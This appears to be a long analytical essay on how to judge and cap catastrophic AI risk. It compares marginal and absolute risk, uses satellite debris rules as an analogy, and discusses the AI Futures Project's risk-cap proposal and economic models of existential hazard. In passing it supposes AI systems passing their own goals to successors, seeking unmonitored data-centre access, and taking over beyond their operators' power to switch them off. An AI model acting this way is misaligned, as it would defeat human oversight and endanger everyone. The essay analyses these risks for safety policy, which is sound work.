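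A competitor's safeguards are also hard to judge from outside. Companies keep some of them confidential, different methods can give equal protection, and the model's behaviour doesn't reveal every measure behind it. OpenAI cites its own pause in training as a safety decision it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A company that doesn't know its competitors' standards can't rigorously confirm that their safeguards are weaker, as OpenAI's clause requires. Joint testing could help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried it.

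A new model's effect on total risk also depends on the kind of harm, so even perfect information about the competitor wouldn't settle it. The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist already has access to a capable model with no safeguards, a second one may not help him. That holds only if he knows about the first model and can easily switch to it. If 30 of 100 would-be attackers have never heard of the unprotected model or can't run it, safeguards on a better-known model can still stop those 30.

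The second model must also add nothing when someone uses it alongside the first. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely. They cite work by Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt on how attackers can split a harmful task into parts and give each part to the model best suited to it.

The argument fails for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose one company's chatbot has 10 million users and no safeguard against dangerous medical advice, and it seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year, or 100 people. A competitor's chatbot has 40 million users and a safeguard that reduces the rate to one in a million, so it harms 40. If the competitor drops the safeguard, its chatbot becomes no riskier for each user than the first company's, but 40 million more people face that higher risk, and the total number of people harmed each year rises from 140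 to 500.

Williams and colleagues think the argument applies even less well to loss of control over AI. If one model has a 1 percent chance of causing it, a second such model could double the probability, and several escaped systems might also share code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour.

### Twenty small increases

Even if a company gets all of these judgements right, total risk could still rise, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), Jide Alaga and Michael Chen distinguish a *pre-AI* baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a *post-AI* baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. They argue that with a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe enough while total risk becomes unacceptable. They also find that developers do not consistently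 specify which baseline they use.

Suppose a release passes if it raises risk by no more than 5 percent of the level before it. Twenty releases that each raise it by the full 5 percent would all pass, and together they would multiply the risk by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65. A risk of 1 percent a year would become 2.65 percent. Five companies that each released four models a year would reach that level in one year, though each company's own releases would raise the risk by only about 22 percent. If the companies instead compared every release with the original level and allowed a total rise of at most 50 percent, the ninth release would fail.

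Stating each increase in percentage points, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, slows the growth in risk but doesn't stop it. Twenty increases of 0.05 points would double a 1 percent risk.

This kind of rule also rewards small steps. One release that raised risk by 20 percent would fail, while four successive releases that each raised it by 5 percent would pass and add slightly more risk in total.

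Safeguards can weaken in the same way. If one company drops its protections, others may follow to avoid losing customers. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer helps, because a company that keeps it won't become the least protective. But the promise sets no minimum level of protection, so how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards still depends on the least careful developer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* contrasts this with most mature safety-critical industries, which judge systems against predefined criteria and a stable baseline. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

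A fixed baseline also has a drawback. Once an open-weight model has made a dangerous capability permanently available, a company that compares its next model with 2023 will count danger that withholding the model can no longer prevent. For a decision about one release, the post-AI baseline gives a better estimate of what withholding would achieve. But it can't show how much risk has built up since 2023, so a developer needs to report both comparisons.

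### When every developer is dangerous

Some critics reject marginal risk altogether as a test of what is acceptable. They argue that if a virus laboratory's security is so poor that it has a 1 percent chance of starting a pandemic each month, the existence of a second, equally careless laboratory doesn't make the first acceptable.

Marginal risk is a sensible test in that case. With two such laboratories, the monthly risk is 1.99 percent, and closing either one lowers it to 1 percent. Each laboratory therefore adds almost a full percentage point, and neither can claim that it makes little difference. The test goes wrong when the individual risks are large.

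If three AI developers each had an independent 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. If one developer shut down, the chance would still be 1 − 0.2², or 96 percent. Each developer could correctly say that its marginal risk is only 3.2 percentage points, although the three together make catastrophe almost certain. The table repeats the calculation for safer developers.

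| Chance that each developer causes a catastrophe | Total with three developers | Total with two | Marginal risk of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97% | 1.99% | 0.98 points |
| 5% | 14.3% | 9.8% | 4.5 points |
| 20% | 48.8% | 36.0% | 12.8 points |
| 80% | 99.2% | 96.0% | 3.2 points |

A developer with an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe has a lower marginal risk here than one with a 5 percent chance, because the first developer's competitors would probably cause the catastrophe anyway. A rule that allowed each developer a marginal risk of up to 4 percentage points would reject all three in the 5 percent row and accept all three in the 80 percent row.

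The result is similar if the first superintelligence determines everyone's future. Suppose each developer has an 80 percent chance of building a superintelligence, and the first one built has a 10 percent chance of being safe and preventing later dangerous ones. The chance of catastrophe is then 89.3 percent with three developers and 86.4 percent with two.

Courts have dealt with harms like this. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for the death.

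The calculation also assumes that the remaining developers behave as before. If one company's withdrawal led the other two to slow down, lowering each one's risk from 80 to 60 percent, the total would drop to 84 percent rather than 96. Conversely, Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies include competitors' expected future models in their baselines, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

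### What defenders can answer

People who judge models by marginal risk can accept this arithmetic and reply that a company controls only its own decisions. In the 80 percent case, one developer's withdrawal would still leave a 96 percent risk. The developer can reasonably want to know this, as long as it doesn't present the 3.2 points its model adds as proof that the model is safe. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when it thinks its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add relatively little to the total.

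A careful company might also make its competitors safer, by sharing research or helping to win better regulation. Many people at AI companies justify their work this way. In the three-developer case, a third developer with an 80 percent risk of its own would have to bring the other two down from 80 to about 55 percent each to offset the danger it adds. If its own risk were 20 percent, it would only have to bring them down to just under 78 percent. The justification is therefore much more believable from a company with a low absolute risk, and a comparison with competitors can't establish whether a company's absolute risk is low.

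Even if the careful company achieved this, the total risk would still be 96 percent. The company would have been right to stay in business, but the outcome would be unacceptable by almost any standard. Only a change in what all the developers do could fix that. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common standards under which every company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass an agreed capability limit. As InfoCom reports, they leave open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments might play.

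## The view that total risk needs a fixed limit

Even if every developer followed common standards, total risk could still grow if those standards applied to each model or use separately. People who want a fixed limit on total risk would instead first decide how much risk society will accept from all AI over a given period, then divide that amount among the developers.

A fixed limit on total risk would work much like an emissions cap. Once total risk reached the limit, AI use could grow only if the average risk per query fell. If a government accepted a 0.1 percent chance a year of some catastrophe from AI, a billion queries a day would reach that limit at an average risk of 2.7 in a quadrillion per query. If people then sent four times as many queries, developers would have to cut the average risk to a quarter of that or turn some queries away. Under a fixed standard per query, they could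 answer all of them, and total risk would quadruple.

### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit. A *risk threshold* is the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. A *capability threshold*, the kind AI companies mostly use, is something a model can do, such as giving a terrorist workable instructions for a biological weapon. Once a model can do it, the company has to add safeguards.

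Capability is easier to test than risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. But these factors can change while the model stays the same. If twice as many would-be attackers get access to a model, the risk roughly doubles, even though no model has crossed a new capability threshold.

A risk threshold also has to cover everything that contributes to the total. US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, about the same as the three old limits combined. But the new limit applies to each launch separately, so it doesn't restrict the number of launches. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours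 likewise doesn't restrict how many hours airlines fly.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in stating the acceptable risk directly. A company that sets its limit before estimating the risk will find it harder to decide that the estimate is acceptable. The risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons can be compared on one scale, so safety spending can go where it prevents the most harm. Companies can also look for the cheapest protection that works.

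Choosing the limit is hard, though. Across industries and countries, the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. Estimates of AI risk are also still unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and that neither companies nor regulators base a decision on a risk estimate alone until the estimates improve. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits. Their proposal is much weaker than a binding cap, but it still requires someone to say how much risk is too much.

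### Satellites that each met the limit

Satellite regulation shows what can happen when risk is limited per unit and the number of units grows rapidly. In 2001, the US government adopted a guideline that debris from any one spacecraft falling back to Earth should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring or killing someone. Companies later began to launch *constellations*, fleets of hundreds or thousands of satellites that work together and need regular replacement.

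According to the *Report on Mega-Constellations to the Government of Canada* (2021), each of SpaceX's original Starlink internet satellites had a casualty risk of about 1 in 20,000, half the limit for a single satellite. If all 12,000 satellites SpaceX had approval for had kept that design, the expected number of casualties from their return to Earth would have been 0.6, with about a 45 percent chance of at least one. SpaceX had also applied to launch another 30,000, which would have raised the expected number to 2.1.

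The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US commercial satellites, approved the original design based on the risk from each satellite. People noticed the combined risk only afterwards, and SpaceX then set out to make its satellites burn up completely on the way down.

The FAA's *Report to Congress Reentry Disposal of Satellites* (2023) adds up the risk from falling satellites and the rocket stages that launch them. In 2021, the expected number of casualties on the ground worldwide was 0.072 a year. The FAA projected that this would reach 0.61 a year by 2035, or about one person injured or killed every two years. The projection assumed that companies would complete the 12 large constellations they had proposed and that pieces of Starlink satellites would survive re-entry. Starlink launches accounted for more than 85 percent of the expected risk.

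The risk to any one person was 75 in a trillion in 2021, and even an eightfold rise would leave it below one in a billion. A regulator who looked only at individual risk would see no problem at either level.

SpaceX strongly disputed the projection. In a letter obtained by SpaceNews, its principal engineer David Goldstein wrote that Starlink satellites burn up fully. He objected that the analysis relied on outdated figures for the size of the constellations and on a 23-year-old NASA study of Iridium satellites, which weren't designed to burn up. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit, did the technical work for the FAA and assumed that each Starlink satellite could leave three 300-gram pieces. In The Week's *Yes, satellites could fall from the sky*, the corporation defends this as a conservative estimate and says that even a little debris per satellite can add up to a significant risk over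 thousands of re-entries.

By then 358 Starlink satellites had come down, and nobody had reported any debris reaching the ground. The lack of injuries is very weak evidence of safety, because even at the original risk of 1 in 20,000 each, 358 satellites would be expected to cause only 0.018 casualties. But SpaceX may well be right, and the FAA itself wrote that the rise in risk would be minimal if the satellites left no debris.

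In that case, a better design solved the problem without a cap, as people who trust in falling risk per use would expect. But the 1 in 10,000 rule hadn't required the improvement, because the original satellites already met it. The reason to improve the design became clear only when someone multiplied the risk per satellite by the number of satellites.

Rockets have had the same problem, and there is less sign of a solution. Byers and Wright (2022), in *Unnecessary risks created by uncontrolled rocket reentries*, argue that a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 per re-entry doesn't account for the growing number of launches, and that governments often waive the limit when compliance costs too much. Goldstein's letter didn't address the danger from falling rockets.

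### Who gets the allowance

A limit on total risk has to be divided. Since 2019, the US government has advised operators to limit the cumulative casualty risk of a large satellite constellation, without giving a number. The FCC asked for comments on making this a binding rule but had not adopted one by September 2023. Companies with large constellations mostly wanted the agency to assess each spacecraft separately, while commenters without them wanted it to assess the total risk.

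The FAA describes several choices regulators would face in applying an annual limit. They could give the allowance to whoever applies first, or split it equally among the year's applicants, who would then all have to apply by the start of the year. They could also average the risk over several years. They would need to decide whether to count a satellite's risk in the year it is launched or the year it falls back to Earth, though the year it falls is hard to predict. Open-weight AI models raise a similar difficulty because people may keep using them for years after release.

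Dividing the allowance by the number of satellites wouldn't work well either, because the size of a constellation alone is a poor guide to the danger of collisions in orbit, and so is the risk of a single satellite. *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (2026) finds that a planned constellation of 528 satellites, among the smallest it covers, exceeds its threshold for instability.

Incumbents may also shape a cap to keep newcomers out. *A simplified engineering algorithm for collision risk assessment and classification* (2026) proposes a limit on the summed collision risk of a whole constellation as one option for operators. To address the concern about newcomers, it applies the limit only to cheap satellites in large fleets and crowded orbits, so a small operator would face a small cap or none. An AI regulator could similarly exempt small developers, but only if their models were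 much less dangerous, because a single release can matter more than a small satellite fleet.

### One percent per company per month

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to slow, or "pace", the development of the most capable AI. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had just signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to make such pacing possible. Under the proposal, the government could pause improvements in frontier models, require companies to reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, allow companies to automate AI research only with models at least nine months old, or cap risk. The group considers the cap the best option if the government can run it competently.

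Independent assessors would work inside each company with the same access as an employee. Each would estimate the existential risk from the company's operations over a specified future period. They would have to do this in advance because the catastrophe would be irreversible. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company's average to stay below a limit.

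The cap would reward safer choices as well as slower development. A company could lower its assessed risk by using an algorithm that is ten times less efficient but safer, or by withdrawing a model it caught trying to pass on its own goals to its successor. A company with strong evidence of safety could also move faster. Fixed limits on computing power give companies much less reason to do any of this.

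The example limit is an average of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. It comes from a scenario in which three companies go from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The AI Futures Project guesses that a risk cap could reduce that chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. A 40 percent chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which comes to a little under 1 percent per company per month when divided across three companies and 18 months.

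If three companies each run a 1 percent risk of catastrophe per month for 18 months, the cumulative hazard is 3 × 0.01 × 18 = 0.54, which corresponds to about a 42 percent chance of catastrophe. Limiting each company's monthly risk therefore doesn't cap the total, which grows with the number of companies and months.

| Companies at 1 percent a month | After 18 months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|
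| 3 | 42% | 59% |
| 4 | 51% | 70% |
| 5 | 59% | 78% |

The column for 30 months matters because the cap is meant to buy time, and 18 months is the time for development at full speed. If the three companies took an extra year, each would have to average about 0.57 percent risk a month to keep the total at 40 percent. A fixed limit on the total would also have to give each company less whenever another one joined. The AI Futures Project avoids the awkward question of how to divide the allowance by giving every company the same number, but this leaves the total without a fixed limit.

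The group itself calls the threshold "enormously high" and compares it with the aviation limit of one in a billion. It defends the number by pointing to what it thinks the United States could achieve alone if other countries didn't regulate adequately. It also thinks that even 1 percent might be extremely difficult to reach, because AI would be changing quickly. A company might need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for a model that tries to gain unmonitored access to a data centre. It would also need managers it could trust to follow them. Each company would have to stay near 0.02 percent a month to hold the total at 1 percent over the same 18 months.

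So the number describes what might be feasible in a very dangerous situation. It doesn't show that a 40 percent risk is acceptable, and someone who accepts the group's forecast could reasonably conclude that companies shouldn't enter this period until they can make the risk much lower. The group would prefer an international agreement, which it thinks could provide years or even decades instead of one year.

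The group concedes that its proposal has other weaknesses. Monthly assessments could miss dangers that arise outside the company, such as a competitor stealing a model or training its own on the model's outputs. They might also give companies too little reason to do safety research that becomes useful only years later. It also isn't obvious which event's probability the assessors should estimate. Governments might lose the power to intervene long before AI had killed a billion people, so the group prefers an earlier sign of takeover, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre. It admits that these early signs are still vague and that people may find it harder to agree on them.

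### Why a ceiling requires safety knowledge

The economist Li Gan models this scenario mathematically. A *risk ceiling* limits the hazard in any month. Each stage of AI development also has a deadline, because a rival would otherwise catch up. Gan asks under what conditions a government can promise to stay below the ceiling and meet the deadlines.

The model treats the developers as one laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on capability and research on safety. Its capability F rises from 0, when AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, when AI outperforms top experts. The hazard rate is

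[h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state hazard from models in use, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, which is multiplied by dF/dt, the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 in S halves both kinds of hazard.

Suppose the state hazard and the step hazard are each 2 percent a month before any safety knowledge. If safety knowledge then halves both, the total falls from 4 percent to 2 percent. If the laboratory pauses, the step hazard disappears and 1 percent remains, because the existing model is still in use. A longer pause won't lower that 1 percent unless the laboratory learns more about safety.

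A strict ceiling therefore requires a minimum amount of safety knowledge, S. Just before development ends, F is close to 1, so the hazard is at least h(1) · e^(−S) however slowly the laboratory advances. To finish under a ceiling of c, the laboratory needs S to be at least ln(h(1)/c). Changing the order of its research or taking a break doesn't lower that minimum.

In Gan's scenario, the final model has a state hazard of 2.82 a month before any safety knowledge, which would mean about a 94 percent chance of catastrophe in one month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for all three companies together, or roughly 1.6 percent each. The hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times.

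Safety research normally uses 5 percent of the laboratory's computing power and removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard each month. If the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety research, that research has 20 times as much computing power but progresses only 2.74 times as fast, because of diminishing returns. Halving the hazard then takes 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.

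The laboratory has 30 months, which is the 18 months of full-speed development plus the 12 months of delay that the deadline allows. That is enough if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less than 0.57 times as productive, even spending all 30 months on safety would not be enough. No policy could then keep both promises, so the government would have to accept more risk or more delay.

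### Learn, then replay

The 17.2 months leave no computing power for making the model more capable, so a workable plan needs more time or more productive research. Gan proposes that the laboratory *learn, then replay*. For the first 12 months, it uses all its computing power for safety research and holds capability constant. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late.

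The plan works because computing power keeps growing during the wait. In the scenario it doubles every six months, so after a year the laboratory has four times as much. Capability research that would have taken half of its computing power now takes an eighth, leaving seven eighths for safety while development continues. The final model's hazard must be halved one more time than the minimum calculation assumes, because advancing at full pace adds a step hazard as large as the state hazard.

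Gan finds that this plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the scenario assumes. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. If research is as productive as assumed, the chance under this plan falls to 2 percent.

This would leave customers without AI services from the laboratory for 30 months. Gan estimates the loss at all of the value of the first two years and 13 percent of the value over five years. The five-year loss is much smaller because the laboratory serves customers normally after month 30, with far more computing power and a better model. The loss also depends on what the government can rule out.

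| Lowest productivity the government must allow for (assumed value = 1) | Can it promise both the ceiling and the deadline? | Loss of services over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | None of Gan's plans works |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | No known plan |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% |

In the last row, the laboratory needs only 7.5 months of pure safety research and can serve customers during the replay. This less demanding plan leaves an 8 percent risk because it reduces risk only enough to meet the limit. Better evidence about safety research would therefore be valuable even if it didn't improve the research itself.

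None of these numbers is an estimate of the real risk. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 and 40 percent, and the year of delay from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan set the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause would produce the group's reduction from 75 to 40 percent. Other values, such as the equal split between state and step hazard, are illustrative. The 8 percent follows from these judgments, so it can't be used as evidence for them.

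Some of the conclusions hold when the assumptions change. Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent and found the same productivity requirements, but only because the ceiling fell in proportion to the full-speed risk. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the plan works with slightly less productive research, but customers lose 43 percent of five-year services. The results depend more on the assumption that lessons from early models still protect later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as capability rises, the plan needs more productive research than the scenario assumes.

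A monthly ceiling also guarantees little about the total risk. If the hazard stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be about 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. The plan reaches 8 percent only because the hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end. To guarantee a low total, the government would have to limit the cumulative hazard. For example, to keep the total risk to 10 percent, it would have to limit the cumulative hazard to about 0.105, an average of 0.35 percent a month over 30 months for all companies together.

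A monthly ceiling on hazard can conflict with a limit on cumulative hazard. In one version of the model, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, while half of the early knowledge is lost. A one-year pause then works best if it begins just after month 9, which cuts the risk from 75 to 27 percent. A ceiling of 0.15 a month rules out that date, because the knowledge gained so early wouldn't keep the final models below the ceiling. The best pause that meets the ceiling begins in month 13.5 and leaves a risk of about 32 percent. A limit on cumulative hazard would have let the laboratory choose the earlier date.

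### Objections to a fixed limit

A government that sets a ceiling without knowing how productive safety research is may promise something impossible. Gan simulated a laboratory that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling. The delay grows from 12 months to 25 if research is half as productive as the scenario assumes, and to 52 if it is a quarter as productive. At half the assumed productivity, the ceiling also raises total risk by 6.6 percentage points, because the hazard accumulates over more months.

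Defenders of a ceiling can reply that every policy faces the same uncertainty about how much safety research helps. If the research is unproductive, a ceiling leads to longer delays, while fixed shares of computing power lead to more risk. In Gan's scenario, minimum shares for customers and safety research would raise the risk by 5.4 points if the research achieved nothing. But across ten versions of the model in which safety research works, they lower it by 15 to 71 points. The effect of the ceiling ranges from a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall. This is a fairly good argument for starting with shares of computing power and adding a ceiling once someone has measured how much safety research helps. The AI Futures Project also recommends starting with the simpler rules.

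Assessors would come under great pressure because their estimates would decide whether companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars could release their products. Suppose one assessor puts a company's risk at 0.2 percent a month and another at 3 percent. With equal weights, the average is 1.6 percent, and the company fails a 1 percent limit. If the more optimistic assessor gets three quarters of the weight, the average is 0.9 percent, and the company passes although nothing about its models has changed. The AI Futures Project warns that a government could also use such judgments to punish a company it dislikes, and it would be hard to prove that the assessors were biased. Rules about computing power are easier to check and apply to every company equally.

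Koessler and colleagues suggest ways to guard against estimates that are too low. Regulators can check the company's work or require more outside assessors with different backgrounds. They can also split the estimate among assessors, so that one estimates how much a model helps someone plan a biological attack, another how much it helps them obtain the materials, and so on. An assessor who sees only one stage can't easily adjust the answer to bring the total under the limit. These measures make deliberate manipulation harder, but they don't help if all the assessors share the same mistaken belief.

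The most serious objection to a national cap is that it would not bind foreign developers. The FAA faced a smaller version of this problem, because it has no authority over satellites that foreign companies launch from other countries. With AI, a domestic slowdown might also let a less careful foreign developer take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that US companies are four to eight months ahead of China, and that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped. It expects Chinese progress to slow too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and research. It also thinks US companies could use the time to protect their models from theft, and that China might adopt similar rules for its own safety.

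If these hopes failed and China were about to take the lead, the AI Futures Project would let American companies speed up again. It would also relax the risk limit if China accelerated. The limit would then depend on a competitor's actions, which is the same weakness that judging models by marginal risk has. Only an agreement that also covered China could keep the limit fixed.

Even a worldwide limit would need an end date or a falling rate. Gan's main scenario includes no risk after the 30 months, on the assumption that people will still control the most capable AI and can use it to make its successors safe. If the combined risk from all developers instead continued at 1 percent a month, the cumulative chance of catastrophe would reach 50 percent in less than six years.

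## The view that any lasting hazard ends in catastrophe

The most pessimistic camp doubts that the danger from AI will ever end, whereas in Gan's scenario it ends after 30 months. If every future year carries at least some fixed chance of catastrophe, however small, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero as the years pass. A safeguard that makes AI ten times safer then only delays catastrophe, unless safety keeps improving indefinitely.

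Postponing a catastrophe can still be worth a lot. With a steady hazard of 1 percent a year, the average wait for a catastrophe is 100 years. A safeguard that permanently cuts the hazard to 0.1 percent a year raises the average wait to 1,000 years, while one that removes the hazard for only a decade raises it to 110. Most people would see a large difference between 100 years and 1,000, although all three cases end in catastrophe and are therefore equally bad for someone who cares only about the very long run.

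Surviving forever requires a finite cumulative hazard, but AI doesn't need to meet that standard in practice, because natural disasters also limit how long humanity can last. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural extinction hazard is below one in 870,000 a year. If the natural hazard were exactly one in 870,000, and AI added a constant hazard of one in 10 million a year, the chance that AI would be what caused our extinction would be only about 8 percent. A lasting hazard therefore matters much less if it is tiny, but no AI developer can show that its hazard is anywhere near that low.

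### Existential security and the time of perils

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity's first task is to reach *existential security*, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. He put the existential risk over the next century at about one in six. If every century were that dangerous, the chance of surviving ten of them would be 16 percent. Ord therefore wants people to get through the immediate dangers and also build lasting protections against later ones. A filter on today's chatbot can help with the immediate dangers, but it contributes to lasting protection only if whatever replaces it works at least as well on much more capable models.

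Ord's hope depends on what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", a short dangerous period that leads to a safe one. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this assumption in *High Risk, Low Reward*. Suppose each century of survival has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk, r. The expected value of all future centuries is v(1 − r)/r. Removing this century's risk entirely, but none of the later risk, raises that value to v/r. The gain is v, the value of one century, whatever the risk. At a risk of 20 percent per century, the expected future grows from four centuries to five, and at 1 percent it grows from 99 to 100.

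Safety work has an enormous long-run benefit only if the risk soon falls sharply. If extinction risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.01 percent per century afterwards, removing this century's risk adds about 1,600 centuries to humanity's expected future. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries instead of two, removing this century's risk adds only about 30, because humanity would probably die out before the risk fell.

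There is little direct evidence that such a fall is coming. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, reports forecasts from a tournament on existential risk with 170 participants. The median subject expert gave an engineered pathogen a 1.22 percent chance of killing more than 1 percent of humanity by 2030, an 8 percent chance by 2050 and a 10.25 percent chance by 2100. Those answers imply an annual risk of about 0.36 percent between 2030 and 2050 and 0.05 percent after that, which looks much like a time of perils. But the answers from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, imply a much smaller fall, from 0.06 to 0.05 percent. The two groups nearly agree about the later risk, and neither expects it to vanish this century.

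### How growth could make the world safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect the danger to fade. They begin with a world without safety policy, where the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Suppose the world has to pass through a range of technologies that carries a hazard of 0.2 percent a year. Cutting the time this takes from 50 years to 25 reduces the cumulative hazard from 0.10 to 0.05. Faster progress can therefore lower the total hazard even if it raises the near-term hazard by bringing dangerous inventions sooner.

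Stopping is the worst option in this model because the hazard then stays at its current level permanently. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in catastrophe.

Permanently faster growth can sometimes keep a lasting hazard from making catastrophe certain, but a temporary burst of growth can't. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a year divided by the level of technology, which starts at 1. If technology rises by 0.02 every year, the hazard falls too slowly, and the chance of catastrophe reaches 78 percent after 1,000 years and keeps rising towards 100 percent. If technology instead grows by 2 percent a year, the cumulative hazard never exceeds about 0.5, so the chance of catastrophe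 levels off at about 39 percent.

All of this assumes that every technology speeds up together and that the later ones are safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than any change in overall speed. They also think a model with no policy gives no reason to expect safer technology later, so they add a planner who can trade consumption for safety. The hazard rate becomes

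δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β.

Here A is the level of technology, δ̄ sets the overall scale, and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. The rest goes to safety, either as direct spending or as output lost by banning risky technologies. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. α is positive, and β is larger than both α and 1.

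Because β exceeds α, people can become richer and safer at once. For example, if α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard when people consume all they can. If they instead consume 60 percent of what they could, the hazard falls to 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 times its old level, and their consumption is still 20 percent higher than before.

Whether they choose to do this depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists often describe this with a number, γ. The higher γ is, the less rich people gain from becoming richer. The planner gives up consumption until a little more safety is no longer worth the consumption given up for it. With a standard utility function, this happens when the hazard equals C^(1−γ)/(βV), where C is consumption and V is the value of the future, measured in welfare. If γ is above 1, the hazard falls as C grows.

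A poor society would tolerate a higher hazard than its technology creates, so it adopts every new technology and its hazard rises. Once technology is dangerous enough and people are rich enough, the planner starts to spend on safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, after the pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer.

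Suppose γ is 2 and V has stopped growing. When technology improves eightfold, the planner cuts x to a quarter, so consumption doubles and the hazard halves. If the hazard starts falling from 0.1 percent a year and technology grows by 2 percent a year, the chance that a catastrophe ever occurs is about 14 percent. With 4 percent growth, it is about 7 percent. If γ is 1 instead, the hazard still falls, but so slowly that catastrophe is eventually certain.

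Faster growth also helps because people who expect a better future have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety before the extra wealth arrives.

### What the growth argument leaves out

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, according to *Summary*, a forum post about his paper. But he objects that in the early version, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone, consumption causes the danger, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself. That version also conceded that catastrophe may be impossible to avert if a larger economy creates much more danger and research quickly yields less. The joint paper makes technology raise the hazard directly, and its authors think this answers Thorstad. It does answer his narrow objection, but it still assumes that people can buy enough protection by giving up consumption.

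The model also has a single planner who weighs everyone's losses. AI companies compete, and much of the harm from their models would fall on others, so they have less reason than the planner to spend more on safety as they grow richer. Clancy lists signs that rich countries have been shifting towards safety for decades, including rising spending on health research and growing costs of complying with safety rules. In most of these cases, people buy protection for themselves or governments require it, so the cases are weak evidence about how much AI developers would spend voluntarily.

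Progress also carries step hazard, which rises with speed if experiments are riskier when many happen at once. Suppose AI models in use carry a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, while step hazard is 0.4 percent a year at a pace of one generation a year and grows with the square of the pace.

| Time per generation | Hazard from models in use | Hazard from advancing | Total per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
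| 10 years | 1.00% | 0.04% | 1.04% |
| 2 years | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.40% |
| 1 year | 0.10% | 0.40% | 0.50% |
| 6 months | 0.05% | 0.80% | 0.85% |

The safest pace in the table is one generation every two years, and much slower or much faster paces are worse. In the newer version of their paper, posted in December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. In a passage of that version that appears in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business readers, they add that the safest rate can be finite, as it is in the table. 2PM itself concludes that speed is the only way to reduce exposure to danger, which goes well beyond the paper. A government that thought AI was already moving faster than the safest pace could use the same model to argue for slowing down.

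*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It studies what happens if AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. Even a hazard that rises only with the logarithm of consumption becomes very dangerous over a century. If it rises by 0.1 percentage points a year, as in the earlier example, the chance of extinction within that century is above 99 percent. If it levels off at 0.5 percent a year, the chance is still 39 percent.

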